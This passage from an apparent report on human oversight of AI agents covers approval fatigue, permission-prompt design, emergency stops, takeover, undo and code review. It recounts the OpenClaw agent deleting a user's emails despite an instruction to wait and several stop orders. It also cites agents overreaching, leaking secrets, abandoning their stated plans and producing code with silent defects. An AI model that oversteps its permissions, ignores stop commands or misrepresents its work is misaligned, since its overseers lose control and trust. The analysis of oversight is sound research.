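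This result concerns people who approve one command after another while trying to do something else. Reviewing only the few actions that the check was unsure about, or reviewing the finished work, is a different job, so the result may not apply to it. The check also missed 116 dangerous commands, which a better form of human review might catch.

The 13.6% figure may not fully apply to ordinary work. The testers had none of their own files at stake, and the setting may have relaxed them. In the survey for *Let the Agent Do It?*, 82.2% of practitioners said they were more willing to grant permission in a controlled or isolated environment. People working on their own projects might be more alert, but they might also be more rushed.

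The testers' skill is also unclear. Anthropic calls them "paid professional testers" in its text, but they are "paid developers" in a chart caption transcribed in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Willison, 2026), a software blogger's response to the announcement. The results are not broken down by experience, disability or language, so the average could hide a group that caught most of the commands, or one that caught almost none because its members read English slowly or used a screen reader that handled the prompt badly.

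Fatigue could explain the decline over a session, since Mackworth's watchers also missed more as time passed. Differences between testers could also explain it. Anthropic does not say whether the dangerous prompt appeared at a random point. If it did not, the testers who had already answered 50 prompts when they saw it may have been those who clicked fastest from the start.

The post also doesn't give a false-alarm rate for the experiment, in which a tester who refused everything would have scored 100%. The check doesn't seem to succeed by refusing everything, since it blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by employees in Anthropic's earlier tests. But it also missed 17% of the 52 real cases in those tests where the agent had gone too far. The earlier post describes the check as "arguably a regression" for people who approve every action carefully.

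Anthropic makes and sells the product, and it published the results as it made the check the default for new sessions on several plans, so independent researchers should repeat the experiment. Still, these weaknesses would have to be very large to account for the whole gap of 75 percentage points.

Smaller studies have found that people catch much more. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had people without software backgrounds supervise an agent through a simulated day of errands. The 34 participants who had to approve every action refused 59.6% of those that went beyond the assigned task, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass. They saw only 18 prompts, all in plain language, of which 7 were overreach, and they had no other work to do. It is probably harder to catch one bad request among dozens of routine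 ones while trying to finish some code. The two detection rates are also not directly comparable, because a user might reasonably welcome some of what Yan counted as overreach. For example, 88% of these participants let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight.

### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, from accounts that had agreed to let the company use their data. An AI model graded each session from 0 to 10 on the severity of any harm and on how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Harm with a severity score of 7 or more, such as deleting rows from a company's live database, counted as serious. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

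Both percentages are shares of flagged sessions, and the post does not give the total number of sessions in each mode, so readers cannot tell from them which mode is safer. For example, each mode could have 10,000 sessions, 10 of them seriously harmful. If the safety systems flagged all the harmful sessions, and flagged 160 sessions in total in manual mode and 420 in auto mode, the shares would be 6.3% and 2.4%, even though the two modes were equally safe. The systems might flag more harmless sessions in auto mode if, for example, those sessions run longer.

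Users also chose their own mode, so the groups may differ in skill and the work they do. The comparison agrees with the experiment, and the gap held at every severity level Anthropic tested. But the comparison adds little independent support for the claim that the check prevents harm.

### How practitioners decide

*Let the Agent Do It?*, an October 2026 study, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115. It suggests that people judge a request by whether it changes anything, whether they expected it, how far it reaches and where the agent is running, and that they rarely work out everything it would do. Of the 107 survey respondents who answered questions about permissions, 76.6% said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain greater privileges, and 63.6% said they do so when a request is unexpected. Almost all (98.1%) were more willing to grant read-only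 access.

These rules of thumb save effort and are often right, but they can fail when the danger is one they don't cover. Reading changes no files, for example, but it can expose secrets. Zhong and colleagues classified 207 reported incidents and demonstrated attacks in which coding agents misused files, and 17% of them involved leaked secrets. Many practitioners recognise this danger when the request names sensitive material, and 61.7% said they would never grant access to sensitive data.

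Of those surveyed, 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully, while 33.6% skim them and 20.6% approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, which the researchers think is probably an underestimate. One interviewee worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" after repeatedly seeing similar requests. Another complained that clicking every ten seconds defeated the purpose of working faster. The researchers therefore warn against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference. A system that learned from these clicks would approve more requests, even though the clicks may only show that the person was tired.

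Developers who carefully review their agents' code seem only slightly less likely to approve agents' actions without close review. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers and found that 64% often approve at least one type of action without close review. The figure was 61% among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote and 67% among everyone else. A developer can find errors by inspecting finished code, but a command that deletes data or reads a password may leave no trace in that code.

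Of the developers who knew of a security or privacy incident or a concerning practice involving agents, 70% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. Developers working on safety-critical systems also reported doing this more for six of the seven types of action. Heavy users may both hear of more incidents and face more prompts, but the link between awareness and approval without close review remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. The survey relies on self-reports and cannot show causation, but it gives little reason to expect that hearing about incidents will make people read prompts.

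People who approve an agent's actions less carefully may still be overseeing it. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, a news article on an Anthropic study, reports that new users approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions and experienced users in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more, at a rate of about 9% compared with 5% for new users. Some may have stopped judging each step and started intervening when something looks wrong, which is reasonable if they notice problems in time.

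### Remedies and the evidence for them

Designers of computer security warnings met these problems long before AI agents, and *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) summarises some of that history. Böhme and Köpsell (2010) found that people accept consent dialogs almost automatically when they resemble familiar boilerplate. Felt and colleagues (2012) reported that few people noticed or understood the permission screens shown when they installed Android apps. A large study of browser warnings by Akhawe and Felt (2013) was more encouraging, because it showed that a warning's effectiveness depends strongly on its design.

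Failures with coding agents suggest that people receive too many approval prompts and learn too little from each one. Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports of agents misusing files and found that weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let actions go ahead automatically, and in 31, the prompt did not give enough information for a sound decision (some reports involved both). Public reports over-represent dramatic failures, so these counts don't measure how common either problem is.

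The number of prompts is easy to reduce. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem*, Anthropic reports 84% fewer prompts in Claude Code when commands run in a sandbox, which limits what they can reach. Showing that people then read the remaining prompts more closely is harder. In Yan's study, a second group saw only 10 prompts because an AI model had already approved eight harmless actions. This group blocked 53.9% of overreach, no better than the 59.6% blocked by the group that saw all 18 prompts.

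A third group wrote standing rules, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They saw 10.9 prompts on average, and their blocking rate was about 20 percentage points lower than that of the group that approved everything by hand, after statistical adjustment. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed most decisions, and approved two-thirds of the overreach they were then asked about. They felt as much in control as the other groups. Yan cannot say why they approved so much. A session of about 11 minutes is also a weak test of whether fewer prompts prevent fatigue, since Anthropic's testers were at their worst after 50.

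Putting better information in the prompt has stronger support. Hossain and colleagues consider a user who asks an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv and asks for approval to send it. The tool, the recipient and the file name all look fine, so a person who judges the request by those features will approve it. The researchers' alternative prompt quotes the user's original restriction and, just above the buttons, states that the attachment was built from raw invoice rows. It also links to the events behind that statement, as recorded by a monitor rather than reported by the agent.

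Eighty volunteers tested four prompts, 20 for each design. Each volunteer made 12 decisions, half of them on requests that broke the user's instructions.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Details, the user's instructions and a log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
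| The same facts, arranged around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people the facts. Stating the consequence may have helped too. It did 7.9 points better than the log after adjustment, but the 95% interval ran from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse. When the violation depended on a chain of several steps, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with each design. The statements in this test were always correct, but the researchers' monitor detected 89.2% of violations in a separate test, and a prompt that omits a violation could reassure the person reading it.

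The better prompt also took twice as long to answer as the short description, and participants found it more demanding. At a hundred prompts a day, the extra 17 seconds per prompt would add up to almost half an hour, and concentrating on one prompt leaves a person with less attention for the next. Clear statements of consequences therefore seem practical only with fewer prompts. The participants also expected to judge requests, and half the requests they saw were bad, so the benefit might be smaller in ordinary work, where bad requests are rare.

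If people accept prompts that look like familiar boilerplate, varying the wording might make them pause. The older research makes this plausible, but people get used to new designs too. Moving the buttons around would also burden people who have learned where to find them, including many who use a screen reader. It seems more useful to reserve a distinct design for the requests that deserve it. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests showing whether an action can be undone and, when it cannot, giving a stronger warning or asking for a second confirmation. This requires software that can recognise which actions are irreversible.

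Urging users to be careful is even easier, and probably less effective. Mitchell and colleagues point out that companies tell users to "audit", "review" and "double-check", but that the mechanisms for doing so effectively are virtually absent.

A forced delay gives people time to read a prompt, but they may still not read it. In the study by Hossain and colleagues, the consequence prompt led to fewer unsafe approvals than the log even though people answered it about five seconds faster, so extra time does not by itself explain better decisions. A delay on every prompt would also hold up people who already read carefully and give everyone another reason to choose "don't ask again". A delay makes more sense before a rare and irreversible action.

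Yan proposes a different kind of delay, which the study did not test. Before a reversible action, the interface would show a short countdown and then let the agent proceed unless the user cancels. This would remove many clicks, but it would also move the person from in the loop to on the loop, in Baum and Laux's terms, because doing nothing would count as consent. Someone who reads slowly or has stepped away would approve every request by default.

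## Controls for stopping, taking over and undoing

An overseer who doesn't approve every action in advance needs a way to interrupt the agent while it works. Engineers have built stop controls into industrial machines for decades, because a press or a robot arm can injure someone before anybody works out what went wrong. Many of their rules for these controls also suit AI agents, although stopping a program with access to somebody's email is different from cutting the power to a machine.

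### What a machine's emergency stop must do

*Safety of machinery* (2015), the International Organization for Standardization's standard ISO 13850, sets the basic rules for emergency stops. One human action must be enough to trigger the stop. The stop must be available at all times and override everything else the machine is doing, without impairing protective functions such as releasing a trapped person. Afterwards, no start command may work on the stopped operations until someone deliberately resets the control, and the reset itself must not start the machine.

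People also have to find and reach the control. *ISO13850*, a guide from the switch manufacturer IDEC, quotes the relevant clauses of the standard. Each operator's station normally needs its own emergency stop, and a hand-operated one should be between 0.6 and 1.7 metres above the floor. The button is red, on a yellow background where practicable, and should carry no text or symbols. IDEC explains that workers speak different languages, and someone who can't read a label may hesitate before pressing the button.

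ISO also requires that people be able to decide to press the stop button without considering the effects. The designer must consider them beforehand, so that stopping creates no new hazard. Someone watching an AI agent may not have that assurance. Pressing Stop might leave a flight booked without a hotel, or discard an hour of good work, and a user who doesn't know what will happen has reason to hesitate.

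By default, the button must stop the whole machine. ISO allows it to stop only a section if, for example, stopping everything would create additional hazards, but people must then be able to see at the button what it controls. Under this rule, the Stop button in Chrome's side panel, which ends Gemini Spark's browsing, would need a label saying that the task may continue.

### Three kinds of stop and their software equivalents

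Universal Robots' manual page *Stop Categories* summarises the three categories of stop defined in IEC 60204-1, an international standard for the electrical equipment of machines. Category 0 removes the power immediately. Category 1 brings the machine to a controlled halt and then removes the power. Category 2 also brings it to a controlled halt but leaves the power on.

The right stop category depends on what a sudden halt would do. Control Design's *How machines stop in emergency situations* (2024), a trade article, gives fire as a case for category 0. A cold mill, which rolls metal sheet under high tension, needs category 1 because cutting the power at once would leave the tension in place and the sheet might break. Category 2 suits short interruptions. OSHA, the US workplace safety agency, describes robots that halt when a worker comes close and resume when the worker leaves. The power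 stays on, but any movement during the standstill triggers an immediate stop. Control Design says an emergency stop is never category 2, which makes sense because a machine with power can move again.

No standard translates these categories for AI agents, but the nearest equivalents are fairly clear.

| Category | Machine | AI agent | Main risk for the agent's user |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Cut the power at once | Kill the agent's process | Half-finished changes remain, and requests already sent may still go through |
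| 1 | Halt under control, then cut the power | Finish the current step safely, then end the process | The current step may be the harmful one |
| 2 | Halt under control, keep the power on | Pause, keeping the plan, files and browser session | The agent can act again if the pause fails |

The equivalent of a category 1 stop, which lets the agent finish its current step, works only if the steps are small. Suppose an agent is moving 500 photos by copying them to a new drive and then deleting the originals. If each step handles one photo, finishing the current step deletes at most one more original. If deleting all the originals is a single step, an agent stopped partway through it will still delete them all.

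Killing the process is also an inexact match for category 0, which on a machine removes power from the actuators, the motors and cylinders that produce movement. An email agent acts through its credentials, the passwords and access keys that let it use an account. Withdrawing them can stop the agent's actions even if another copy of the process is still running on a distant server. However, some services accept an issued key until it expires, and an agent without access cannot clean up after itself. An emergency stop that withdraws the credentials and also ends the process would cover more failures than either measure alone.

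### The OpenClaw inbox

In February 2026, many people learned what happens when the user of an AI agent has no stop control within reach. Summer Yue, a director at Meta, works on alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend. According to Tom's Hardware, Yue had an agent called OpenClaw archiving old email from some accounts on a Mac mini, a small desktop computer. Yue asked it to check one more inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, and added "don't action until I tell you to."

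The agent began deleting emails. The software blogger Willison (2026) reproduced Yue's account with a description of the chat. At 6:00 pm, Yue asked the agent what it was doing. Yue then wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03, but the agent kept running commands. A note in one command described a "nuclear option" that would trash everything older than 15 February except emails on a list to keep. Another note read "Keep looping until we clear everything old".

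Yue could not stop the agent from the phone, so she ran to the Mac mini "like I was defusing a bomb" and killed the processes there. The OECD's AI incident database entry, *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent*, reports the loss of hundreds of emails, though an AI system wrote that summary. The agent later produced an apology that included the promise "It won't happen again", according to IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'*. Yue's post about the incident had close to 10 million views by early March, according to Fortune (2026).

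Yue had the right to stop the agent and noticed the problem while it was happening, but the stop control failed. Several separate weaknesses contributed to the loss.

One problem was that Yue's orders to stop were chat messages to the agent, the same system that was doing the deleting. On a machine, the emergency stop overrides the program that moves the arm. OpenClaw (2026), the notes for a release numbered 24 February, lists more phrases that trigger a stop, including "stop openclaw" and an exact "do not do that". The notes don't mention Yue, but two of Yue's three orders would now match. "Stop don't do anything" might not, because the whole message must match a listed phrase. The update also covers at least nine more languages, which should help people who fall back on their first language in a crisis. Users still have to think of a listed phrase, which they wouldn't have to do with a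 physical stop button.

The original instruction was also weak because it existed only as text in the conversation. An AI model can hold only a limited amount of text, so when a conversation grows too long, the software compresses the older part, a process called compaction. According to Yue, the real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, and the agent lost the instruction to wait. The same routine had worked well on a small test inbox. Giving the agent read-only access to the mailbox would have been safer, because the email service would have blocked any changes even if the agent forgot the instruction.

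The control that worked was also on a different device from the one in Yue's hand. The clauses that IDEC quotes cover a similar arrangement, in which an operator carries a wireless control station. They require at least one stop to remain permanently available on the machine itself. The maker must also prevent confusion between active and inactive stop buttons, for instance by lighting up the active one. Yue's Mac mini served as the permanent stop. The phone was like an unmarked inactive button, since it accepted the word "stop" but nothing happened. A reasonable rule would be that any device that can start an agent must also be able to stop it.

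Fixing each weakness would have saved a different amount of email. If the agent had had read-only access, Yue would have lost nothing. With a working stop control on the phone, Yue would have lost only what the agent deleted before the first order to stop. Having the Mac mini on the same desk would also have helped, but only after Yue had given up on the phone.

### What each second of delay costs

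The damage an agent does after its overseer has noticed a problem depends on how fast it acts and how long the stop takes:

further actions = actions per second × seconds until the stop takes effect

Suppose an agent acts twice a second and the overseer is 40 seconds from the control. These numbers are illustrative and were not measured in Yue's case. The agent will take 80 more actions before the overseer can stop it, compared with 6 if the overseer can reach a button in 3 seconds. A single action may also affect many items. If each one trashes 20 emails, the agent will trash 1,600 during the 40-second delay.

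The delay in stopping an agent includes the time taken to decide to act, reach the control and operate it, and for the system to respond. It varies greatly between people, and some controls are impossible to reach with assistive technology. Designers should therefore consider the agent's speed as well as the overseer's. An agent that deletes one email every five seconds will delete 8 during a 40-second delay, which limits the damage without requiring anyone to react faster. However, it will also take about 83 minutes to clear 1,000 unwanted emails. As a compromise, the agent could delete slowly at first, while the overseer checks whether it has understood the task.

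Connections fail too. The European Union's 2023 regulation on machinery requires remote-controlled mobile machines to stop automatically if the driver loses control or if no validation signal arrives within a set time. Autonomous mobile machines must be unable to operate while their remote supervisory function is inactive. An agent could follow the same principle by pausing destructive work whenever it loses contact with the overseer's phone. That would be a nuisance for someone who leaves a long task running overnight, so it makes most sense for actions that the person would want to watch. (EU law also requires a way to stop certain AI systems.)

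### Changing part of the work

Stopping everything is wasteful when most of the work is fine, and it can also create a new risk. *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (Herrmann, 2026) gives the example of a truck's automatic braking system, which may brake unnecessarily when a car joins the motorway just in front. Some drivers switch the system off at such places and occasionally forget to switch it back on. Herrmann proposes a button that suspends the system for a set time and signals when it resumes.

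Herrmann uses the term "intervenability" for designing a system so that people can change its behaviour temporarily without shutting it down. Herrmann ranks interventions by the mental effort they require. In the hotel example, the easiest is to pause the agent while a friend confirms the dates. Choosing the room oneself is a little harder, and raising the price limit for this booking is harder again, because the user must anticipate what the agent will do with the new limit. It takes still more effort to change the limit just to see what the agent finds, set a rule for next month's bookings, or adjust a hotel and a flight that depend on each other. Herrmann based the ranking on a theory of how people plan their actions and did not test it on users.

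The idea also brings several requirements for the interface. People need information about the possible effects before they intervene, and they shouldn't have to remember the system's earlier state. The interface must show them, and anyone else the change affects, when an intervention begins and ends and who is in control at each moment. People must be able to reach the controls quickly, end an intervention and, if necessary, reverse it. The system should also record interventions, since frequent ones of the same kind suggest that it needs a permanent change. These requirements are sensible, but no study has derived them from evidence, and Herrmann knows of no complete system that meets them.

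Editing an agent's plan can prevent a whole series of errors, but the user has to foresee them. Correcting a single step is easier because the error is already visible, but later steps may depend on that step. If the agent has used the wrong arrival date to choose both a flight and a hotel, correcting the date only on the hotel form leaves the traveller with a flight and a room on different dates. An interface that let people correct a step would therefore need to show what the agent had already done that depended on it.

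The case for making interventions expire is also less clear for agents than for brakes. Herrmann wants changes to be temporary because other users expect to find the system as they left it. But a user who tells an agent not to use a certain website probably means it for the rest of the task. If that correction disappears during compaction, the user faces a smaller version of Yue's problem. An interface could list the corrections still in force so that people can see when one has lapsed.

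### When people intervened on manipulative websites

Designers can offer many kinds of intervention, but people may use only a few. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports a study of 22 people using mock shopping, social media and video websites. Each of 16 tasks contained one "dark pattern", a design that manipulates the user, such as a pre-ticked box for sharing personal data. Participants did eight tasks themselves and oversaw Operator, an OpenAI agent that uses a web browser, on the other eight.

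Participants oversaw the agent by watching a recorded video of it. They could pause the video, let it continue to show approval, or skip the rest to show disagreement. The study can therefore show when people wanted to intervene, but not whether they could have done so in time with a live agent.

Participants usually intervened at the first sign of unexpected behaviour, such as when the agent accepted terms and conditions without scrolling through them, and otherwise tended to accept what it did. When the agent asked for confirmation, such as before placing an order, they almost always checked. This is more encouraging than the behaviour of the coders who approved one prompt after another, though these participants saw far fewer requests.

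People avoided more manipulation when overseeing the agent than when working alone, but in fewer tasks than the paper's text suggests. The text describes results as better in 14 of 16 tasks, whereas the reported rates were better in 10, unchanged in 4 and worse in 2. The agent also accounts for some of the improvement. When Tang and colleagues tested Operator without an overseer, it avoided the manipulation in 11 tasks. If the videos showed similar behaviour, participants could succeed at those tasks by letting the video play.

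The other five tasks are more informative about human judgement, because in the earlier test Operator stopped to ask the user.

| Manipulation | Avoided when working alone | Avoided when overseeing |
|---|---|---|
| Settings selected in advance | 33.3% | 80.0% |
| Confusingly worded choice | 45.5% | 81.8% |
| Forced communication or disclosure | 25.0% | 50.0% |
| Disguised information | 20.0% | 33.3% |
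| Registration that only seems compulsory | 40.0% | 25.0% |

Across these tasks, the simple average rose from 33% to 54%. Only about eleven people did each task in each condition, so the individual rates are rough. Still, a pause that hands the decision to a person seems to help, though many people still seem unaware that they are facing a trick.

Participants reported noticing no manipulation in 66% of the tasks in which they oversaw the agent, compared with 59% of those they did themselves. Their attention narrowed to whatever the agent had chosen. One said, "The AI agent clicked one for me; I did not even see other ones." Eight participants described switching between the agent's written plan and the live page, often missing actions as they did so, and thirteen had to guess why the agent had made a choice. Many avoided manipulation by abandoning the task when something looked odd, but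 they didn't learn what was wrong, and in everyday use they would also be left without the thing they wanted to buy.

Participants wanted the agent to do the typing and leave the choices to them. One suggested that it show the top three options before confirming anything. Tang and colleagues recommend letting either side start a handover. The agent could ask when it is uncertain, and the person could take control at any time. This seems right, because an overseer whose attention follows the agent's choices will often not notice when to take over.

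### How long takeover takes

Research on automated driving offers the clearest measurements of takeover. *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (Eriksson and Stanton, 2017) measured how long 26 drivers in a simulator took to resume control when there was no emergency. The drivers took from about 2 to 26 seconds. A system that allowed only the average time would give many of the slower drivers too little time, so designers need to know the whole range.

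Some of the variation in takeover time depends on the situation and the warning. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) combined 129 studies in *Determinants of Take-Over Time from Automated Driving*. Drivers responded faster in urgent situations, after an earlier takeover in the same experiment, and when the request used sound or vibration, with or without a screen. They responded more slowly when they were holding a device or doing another task that needed their eyes. Someone who supervises an agent while reading other documents is in much the same position as those slower drivers.

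Age has a less consistent effect. *The Influence of Age on the Take-Over of Vehicle Control in Highly Automated Driving* (Körber, Gold and colleagues, 2016) compared 36 drivers aged 28 or younger with 36 aged 60 or older. The older group handled critical situations as well as the younger group but braked more often and harder. In a simulator study of takeover in bad weather, Li, Blythe and colleagues (2018) found that older drivers were slower to respond and to decide. Older people may do the job well in a different way, and a strict time limit could exclude them even when their decisions are sound.

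These times don't apply directly to AI agents, because a driver who looks up can see the road, but a person who takes over a half-completed visa application has to find out what the agent has already entered and whether it is true. That may take minutes, which matters mainly when a ticket reservation is about to expire or a website to log the user out. An interface could show how much time is left and extend it where the website allows.

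Giving the task back can also go wrong. If the traveller takes over, chooses a quieter room and presses "Give back task", an agent still following its old plan may switch back to the cheaper room. Before resuming, the agent could show the changes it has detected and its planned next step, so the traveller can correct any misunderstanding before the agent acts on it.

### What undo can restore

Undo seems to remove much of the need for fast reactions, since a person can let the agent finish and then reverse whatever was wrong. This works well in a system that keeps earlier versions, where a user can restore yesterday's copy of a document the agent ruined. Email in a trash folder is usually recoverable for a while, so letting an agent move messages to the trash is much safer than letting it delete them permanently.

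Once an action reaches other people, reversing it depends on them. Deleting the sender's copy of a message doesn't remove it from the recipient's inbox. Email programs that offer "undo send" generally hold the message for a few seconds so that the user can cancel it before it is sent. A seller may refuse a refund or deduct a cancellation fee, and the buyer may be short of money until the refund arrives. Data leaks are the hardest to undo. Changing a leaked password makes the old one useless, but a person can't change a leaked medical diagnosis.

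Even a reversible action may be hard to reverse on its own. Suppose an agent renames a file and then updates ten documents that link to it. Undoing only the rename breaks the links in all ten. Undoing everything since the rename restores the links but also erases anything the user wrote in those documents afterwards. A useful undo control would show what else the undo will affect before the user confirms it.

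Undo also works only if someone notices the error before the undo period ends. Ten seconds is enough for a person who is watching when the message goes out, but not for someone who reviews the agent's work in the evening, and perhaps not for someone whose screen reader is still reading out the notification. An agent could save messages as drafts and send them together after the user has looked at them. It could also leave irreversible steps such as payment until the end of a task, so that earlier mistakes are easier to correct. Both arrangements slow the work down, and neither helps if the user approves the whole batch without reading it.

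### When disagreeing takes more effort

A control can be visible, quick and effective and still go unused because using it is tiresome. For example, an official who reviews 200 AI recommendations a day might accept one with a click but need 45 seconds to write the reason required to override one. If 20 are wrong, overriding them adds 15 minutes to the day. An official who is behind schedule can save that time by accepting them.

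Hospitals have experience with this kind of friction. When a doctor prescribes a drug, the software may warn of an allergy or a dangerous combination, and the doctor must change the order or override the alert. *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues, 2006) reviewed the research and found override rates between 49% and 96%. Many of these overrides may have been correct, since software often warns about risks that the doctor has already considered.

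Requiring users to give a reason for an override does not guarantee that they will. Grizzle, Mahmood and colleagues (2007) examined overrides at US veterans' hospitals in *Reasons Provided by Prescribers When Overriding Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts*. The software required a reason for overriding the most serious alerts, yet 53% of the responses contained no actual reason. The researchers judged only about 20% of the reasons for these alerts to be clinically useful.

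Making an alert harder to override changes behaviour, but it can also cause harm. Strom, Schinnar and colleagues (2010) tested an alert that made it very difficult to prescribe a particular antibiotic together with warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. Doctors who saw it responded as intended 57% of the time, compared with 13.5% in the control group. The researchers ended the trial early because treatment was delayed for four patients. If an interface makes it that hard to overrule an AI system, people may follow the system even when it is wrong.

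The comparison is imperfect because an override in a hospital lets the doctor carry on as planned. An overseer who overrides an agent has to interrupt its work, which may make the overseer even less willing to disagree. Colleagues and managers also make it harder to disagree. Herrmann argues that many employees will dare to reject an AI result, such as a request to replace a pump, only if their organisation protects or encourages such decisions.

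Reasons for overrides are still valuable because they can show developers where a system goes wrong. An interface could let the override take effect first, then ask the user to choose from a few common reasons and let them add a comment. It could also ask for reasons on a sample of acceptances, so that agreeing is not always easier than overriding.

Under the machinery rules, an emergency stop takes one press of a button, but the instructions that IDEC quotes require someone to inspect the machine and look for the cause before resetting it. If the same rule applied to agents, Yue could have stopped OpenClaw with one press on the phone, and the agent would have stayed off until someone found out why it was deleting the email.

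## Reviewing finished work, once and over months

Many overseers let the agent finish and then review what it has produced, rather than approving each action or watching it work, ready to stop it. This works well for a draft or a piece of code that nobody has used yet, because an error found at that stage does little harm beyond the time it takes to fix. But finished work tends to look polished, and often nothing on the screen gives the reviewer a reason to doubt it.

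### Errors that pass the checks

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, asked 36 people who knew at least basic Python programming to complete six short tasks with a coding agent, in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent wrote correct code for one task, code with a visible defect for another and code with a silent defect for the third. Visible defects made the automatic checks fail and came with a comment exposing the problem. Silent defects passed the checks, so people could find them only by reading the code, thinking through the requirements or writing a suitable test. The researchers had warned participants that the checks covered only basic functions.

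Participants readily noticed the visible defects, but they fixed the silent ones in only 28 of 71 cases (39%).

One task was to add up each member's charges, subtracting refunds and leaving out cancelled charges. The agent's code treated refunds as cancellations, so it ignored them. Whether a test exposed this depended on what the person put into it:

| Test | Correct total | Total from the agent's code |
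|---|---|---|
| A $40 charge and a cancelled $25 charge | $40 | $40 |
| A $40 charge and a $40 refund | $0 | $40 |

Someone who tests a cancellation checks a real requirement and sees the right answer, but the code is still wrong. Rerunning the example supplied with the task, or asking the agent to check its own work, might not reveal the error either.

Nine of the twelve people given this defect fixed it. Only one in twelve fixed a defect in a timetable program that merged back-to-back classes in the same room, such as one from 9 to 10 and another from 10 to 11. The overall figure of 39% therefore depends heavily on which errors the researchers planted.

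### Where the reviews broke down

Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far each review of a silent defect got.

| Stage reached | Round 1 (36 cases) | Round 2 (35 cases) | Total (71 cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did some check beyond the required one | 33 | 32 | 65 |
| Checked something relevant to the task | 18 | 22 | 40 |
| Produced evidence that revealed the defect | 15 | 20 | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 11 | 19 | 30 |
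| Fixed it | 9 | 17 | 26 |

Two more defects were fixed outside this sequence, bringing the total to 28. Someone fixed at least one of them by reading the code and correcting it directly.

Few people skipped the review. Most failures happened because the extra check was too general, as in 23 cases where people did something like rerun the supplied example. In five cases, they tested a plausible risk unrelated to the defect. In another five, they had output that revealed the defect but didn't recognize what it meant. A manager who looked only at whether reviewers had run extra checks would have accepted 65 of the 71 reviews.

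After the first round, the researchers showed participants how their solutions had performed. In the second round, participants fixed 51% of silent defects, up from 28%. They did not check more often, but they were better at recognising what their checks revealed. This suggests that reviewers can improve quickly if they find out what they missed, though in ordinary work they may never find out. The improvement may also reflect suspicion of the experiment, since one participant concluded that "there might be a trap in the questions".

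A visible failure might also make people more careful, but perhaps not for long. Participants fixed a silent defect in 12 of 24 cases when it came immediately after a visible one, and in 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, and overall, participants did equally well whether the silent defect came before or after the visible one.

### Confidence, time and skill

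Participants rated their confidence 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of the cases where they missed the defect. They were only slightly more confident when they had fixed it. A final "Are you sure this is correct?" prompt would therefore have stopped very few of these errors.

It might be better to ask people how carefully they checked compared with their own usual standard. Sixteen participants fixed one silent defect and missed the other. On average, they rated their checking 0.93 points higher on a five-point scale for the task where they fixed the defect. Comparing ratings between people was less informative, because people use such scales differently.

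Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it, though some of the extra time presumably went into the fix. When they fixed it, they also spent a larger share of the time not typing (62% compared with 43%), perhaps because they were reading or thinking. Software that treats an idle keyboard as a sign of inattention could interrupt the best reviewers. Eye movements and heart rate did not reliably distinguish good reviews from bad ones.

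Programmers with more skill in Python fixed more of the silent defects. Beginners fixed 16.7%, intermediate programmers 39.1% and advanced programmers 57.1%. There were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, so one or two more successes in either group would have changed its figure noticeably. The less skilled programmers were not correspondingly less confident. Experience with AI agents had no detectable link to success. Someone may be practised at giving work to an agent and still not know what could be wrong with the result.

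The tasks were short and artificial, with nothing at stake, and one participant admitted trying less hard for that reason. Real code is longer and harder to review, but developers know their own projects better than these participants knew the exercises.

### Shortcuts in everyday review

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* reports on interviews from the summer of 2025 with 17 experienced developers, 12 of them from the researchers' own company. One developer reads and approves every line because colleagues may ask in a meeting exactly how the code works, while others described shortcuts.

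Several people treat the agent's plan as a reliable account of what it did. One, who doesn't follow the steps in between, said, "I just look at the plan." This saves a lot of reading, but in the coding sessions that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich analysed, agents abandoned more than a quarter of their planned steps.

Others rely on passing tests. One developer was willing to treat the code as a black box, provided that a person reviewed the tests and took full responsibility for them. This is defensible because a short list of expected results is easier to review than a long program. But it fails if nobody thought to test a particular case, such as refunds, or if the agent writes both the code and the tests and misunderstands the task the same way in both.

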